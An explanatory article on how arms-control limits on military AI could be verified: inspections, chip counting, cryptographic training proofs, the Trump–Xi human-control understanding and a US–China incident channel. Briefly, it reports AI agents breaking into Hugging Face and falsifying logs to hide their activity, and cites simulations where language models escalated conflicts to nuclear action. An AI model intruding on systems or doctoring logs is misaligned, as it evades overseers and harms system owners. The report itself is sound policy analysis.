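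The owner could reduce this risk by letting inspectors examine only models that it retired a year ago. A rival would learn less from the old weights than from the current ones, although newer versions may share some of the same weaknesses. But inspectors want to know what is on the drones today, and old weights would be poorer evidence of that. The army could also install different weights minutes after the inspectors left.

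Inspectors have sometimes been able to check compliance with a measurement that reveals little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside but carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a model's behaviour that all experts would accept.

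### When military and civilian uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology can make limits on it hard to agree and check. If its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation. If armed forces and the civilian economy both rely on it heavily, close inspection exposes many other secrets.

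The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside the plants to tell which they are doing. The plants do little else, so a visit reveals few unrelated secrets, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects many of them. General-purpose AI models also have both civilian and military uses, since one model can summarise insurance claims or intercepted messages. But an inspector who could see everything in the data centre would learn about banks and hospitals as well as the army. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be rarest for technologies like this, where military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use and inspections would expose unrelated secrets.

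A model that recognises Russian tanks has hardly any civilian use, so an inspector who found it would know it was for military use, but the file may be small enough to hide anywhere.

### Counting chips and data centres

Chips are easier to count than models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record the weights they are training. Inspectors would check the records from a random sample of chips against the training runs the owner had declared. If 1 percent of a country's chips were training a forbidden model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

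This could verify a limit on the largest training runs, which need many thousands of chips for months, but it would miss chips inspectors did not know about. Export records only help with American chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that China orders few of the American chips it can buy because it is trying to build its own. If he is right, those records will cover a shrinking share of China's computing.

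Counting chips would also miss most battlefield models, because training them takes relatively little computing power. Suppose a developer trains a recognition model on 5 million frames, goes through them 100 times, and needs 500 billion calculations per frame. That comes to 2.5 × 10^20 calculations. Eight modern chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would finish in about 22 hours. A frontier language model can take 10^26 calculations, or 400,000 times as many, so a treaty that limited computing power could slow the development of the next large language model without affecting drones.

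### Proofs that do not reveal the weights

Cryptography can let a developer prove how a model was trained without showing the model to anyone. The developer first publishes short codes computed from its training data and finished weights. Changing the data or weights would change the codes, so the developer cannot secretly swap either later. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that running the declared training program on that data gives those weights. The other side can check the proof but learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

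Such a proof avoids much of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computing. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen, one of the more efficient systems. For a model with 10 million weights, Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. At that speed, proving the training of the recognition model in the example above would take about 890 years, though many machines could share the work. Checking the finished proof takes a fraction of a second.

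A method that needs less computing is to repeat small parts of the training. The developer keeps copies of the weights from different stages, the inspector picks two consecutive copies at random, and a computer resumes training from the earlier one to check whether the result matches the later one. Because that computer holds the weights, both governments would need to be confident that it wouldn't leak them, and neither is likely to trust a machine that the other built.

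Neither method can show that a declared training run was the only one. A state could prove everything about a harmless model and train a forbidden one elsewhere, so proofs would be useful mainly alongside a reliable count of chips. The methods also cannot show that data are what their owner claims, because the code for a set of pictures would be equally valid if someone had labelled the tanks as tractors.

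### Shared tests of reliability

Governments could share their methods for testing models, the test results, or the models themselves. They have begun to discuss sharing methods, the least risky option. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

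Sharing test methods could make both sides' models more reliable, but it wouldn't verify anything, because a government can learn a good test and not use it. Sharing test results would verify more. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. But that result would be very weak evidence of how the model performs against an enemy who deliberately looks for failures.

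The owner could also submit one model for testing and field another. Inspectors could detect the switch only if they could compute a code from the weights in a fielded weapon and compare it with the code published for the tested weights.

### Limits on particular uses

States can promise to keep AI out of a particular decision without ranking or inspecting models. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment, with no inspections or penalties.

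A promise to keep humans in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is easy to keep and restrains leaders little, because few would want to give that decision to a machine. The promise also doesn't cover the software leaders rely on to know what is happening. If an early-warning model predicts that missiles will land in ten minutes, the president still decides, but has almost no time to find out whether the model is wrong. Satellites cannot show how much a command post relies on such a model.

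When Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they apparently agreed on something broader. Bessent told CNBC the next day that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would cover far more decisions than the second, because most military decisions are minor.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's account is vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". For now, the military rule rests on an American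 announcement about a private conversation, which is weaker evidence of a commitment than the 2024 statement.

Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the US government has not explained how much human involvement is enough. An officer might have to approve a whole operation or every strike. If an army sends 300 drones to find trucks far behind the front, the looser rule lets one officer approve the launch and the software choose the targets. The stricter rule requires people to confirm up to 300 targets over radio links that the enemy is trying to jam. An army that relies on drones like Ukraine's Hornets could accept the looser rule without changing anything.

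TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A captured drone may show whether it had a radio link, but not whether a person approved its target. An army could record every approval and produce the records after a disputed strike, but the army itself would keep those records.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Gulf News reports that the declaration contained no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a new treaty.

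### A channel for incidents

The firmest result of the year's diplomacy is a promise by the United States and China to talk about AI. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side, and they are almost identical except that they use different names for the technology. They commit the governments to exchange views and set up the channel, but not to limit any model.

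UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides set the next dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place as planned.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably technical staff to do it. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

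Such a channel could stop one side from treating an accident as an attack, although it does not verify anything. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, and 80 percent of such intrusions are accidents. Washington always reports accidents as accidents, but it also calls half of its deliberate attacks accidents. If Washington says this intrusion was an accident, the probability that it was one rises from 80 to 89 percent. If Washington called every deliberate attack an accident, Beijing would learn nothing from the message.

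Technical evidence would make the message more convincing, but it might reveal how the sender's models work. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives a tense period depends on how well it protects such information. The sender may also lack good evidence. VOA notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

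### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in a formal group of experts since 2017. Many members favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. The group works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a treaty.

Most states have tried to speed up talks on autonomous weapons through the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Such resolutions are not binding, and by December 2026 no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force.

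Even a state that supports a ban may define it so narrowly that it restricts little. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics. These include being impossible to stop after launch and being able to learn independently in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the proposal would exempt any drone that can be shut off after launch.

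A ban on autonomous weapons would also be hard to check, because the same drone can run software that waits for a person's approval or software that does not. Inspectors would have to read the code, and the army could change it after the inspection.

### Whether rivals have reason to agree

The political case against restraint is strong too. Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023: private companies lead the work, the product is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, long enough for several generations of models. Fujimoto and Benz want arms control for AI but accept that it may be too early, and they suggest starting with openness measures to build confidence instead of limits.

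Statements from the two governments are no more encouraging. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Bessent has insisted that the understanding about human involvement does not affect the competition. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

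Supporters of restraint reply that some failures, such as a false alarm from an early-warning model, would hurt both sides. The United States therefore wants China's early-warning models to work well, just as it wants China's nuclear weapons to be safe from theft. This interest does not extend to every model. Ukraine gains when Russia's recognition models miss Ukrainian tanks, so it has no reason to help Russia correct them.

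Experiments with language models give some support to the worry about shared failures. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4, played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated the conflicts to some extent, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they do not show how often a current model would recommend escalation in a real headquarters. But a commander on either side who followed such a recommendation could start a war that neither government wanted.

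Limits therefore have the best prospects for models whose mistakes would harm the rival as well as the owner. These are mainly models that support nuclear warning and command, and AI agents that might attack computers by accident. Conflicting interests are less of an obstacle here than the difficulty of proving anything without exposing military secrets.

Even without a treaty, a state can encourage a rival to guard against false alarms. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described how the United States guarded against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States could likewise publish a good method for testing early-warning models against false alarms. It would have to keep its own results secret, because an enemy could use them to learn which false signals the American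 models accept.
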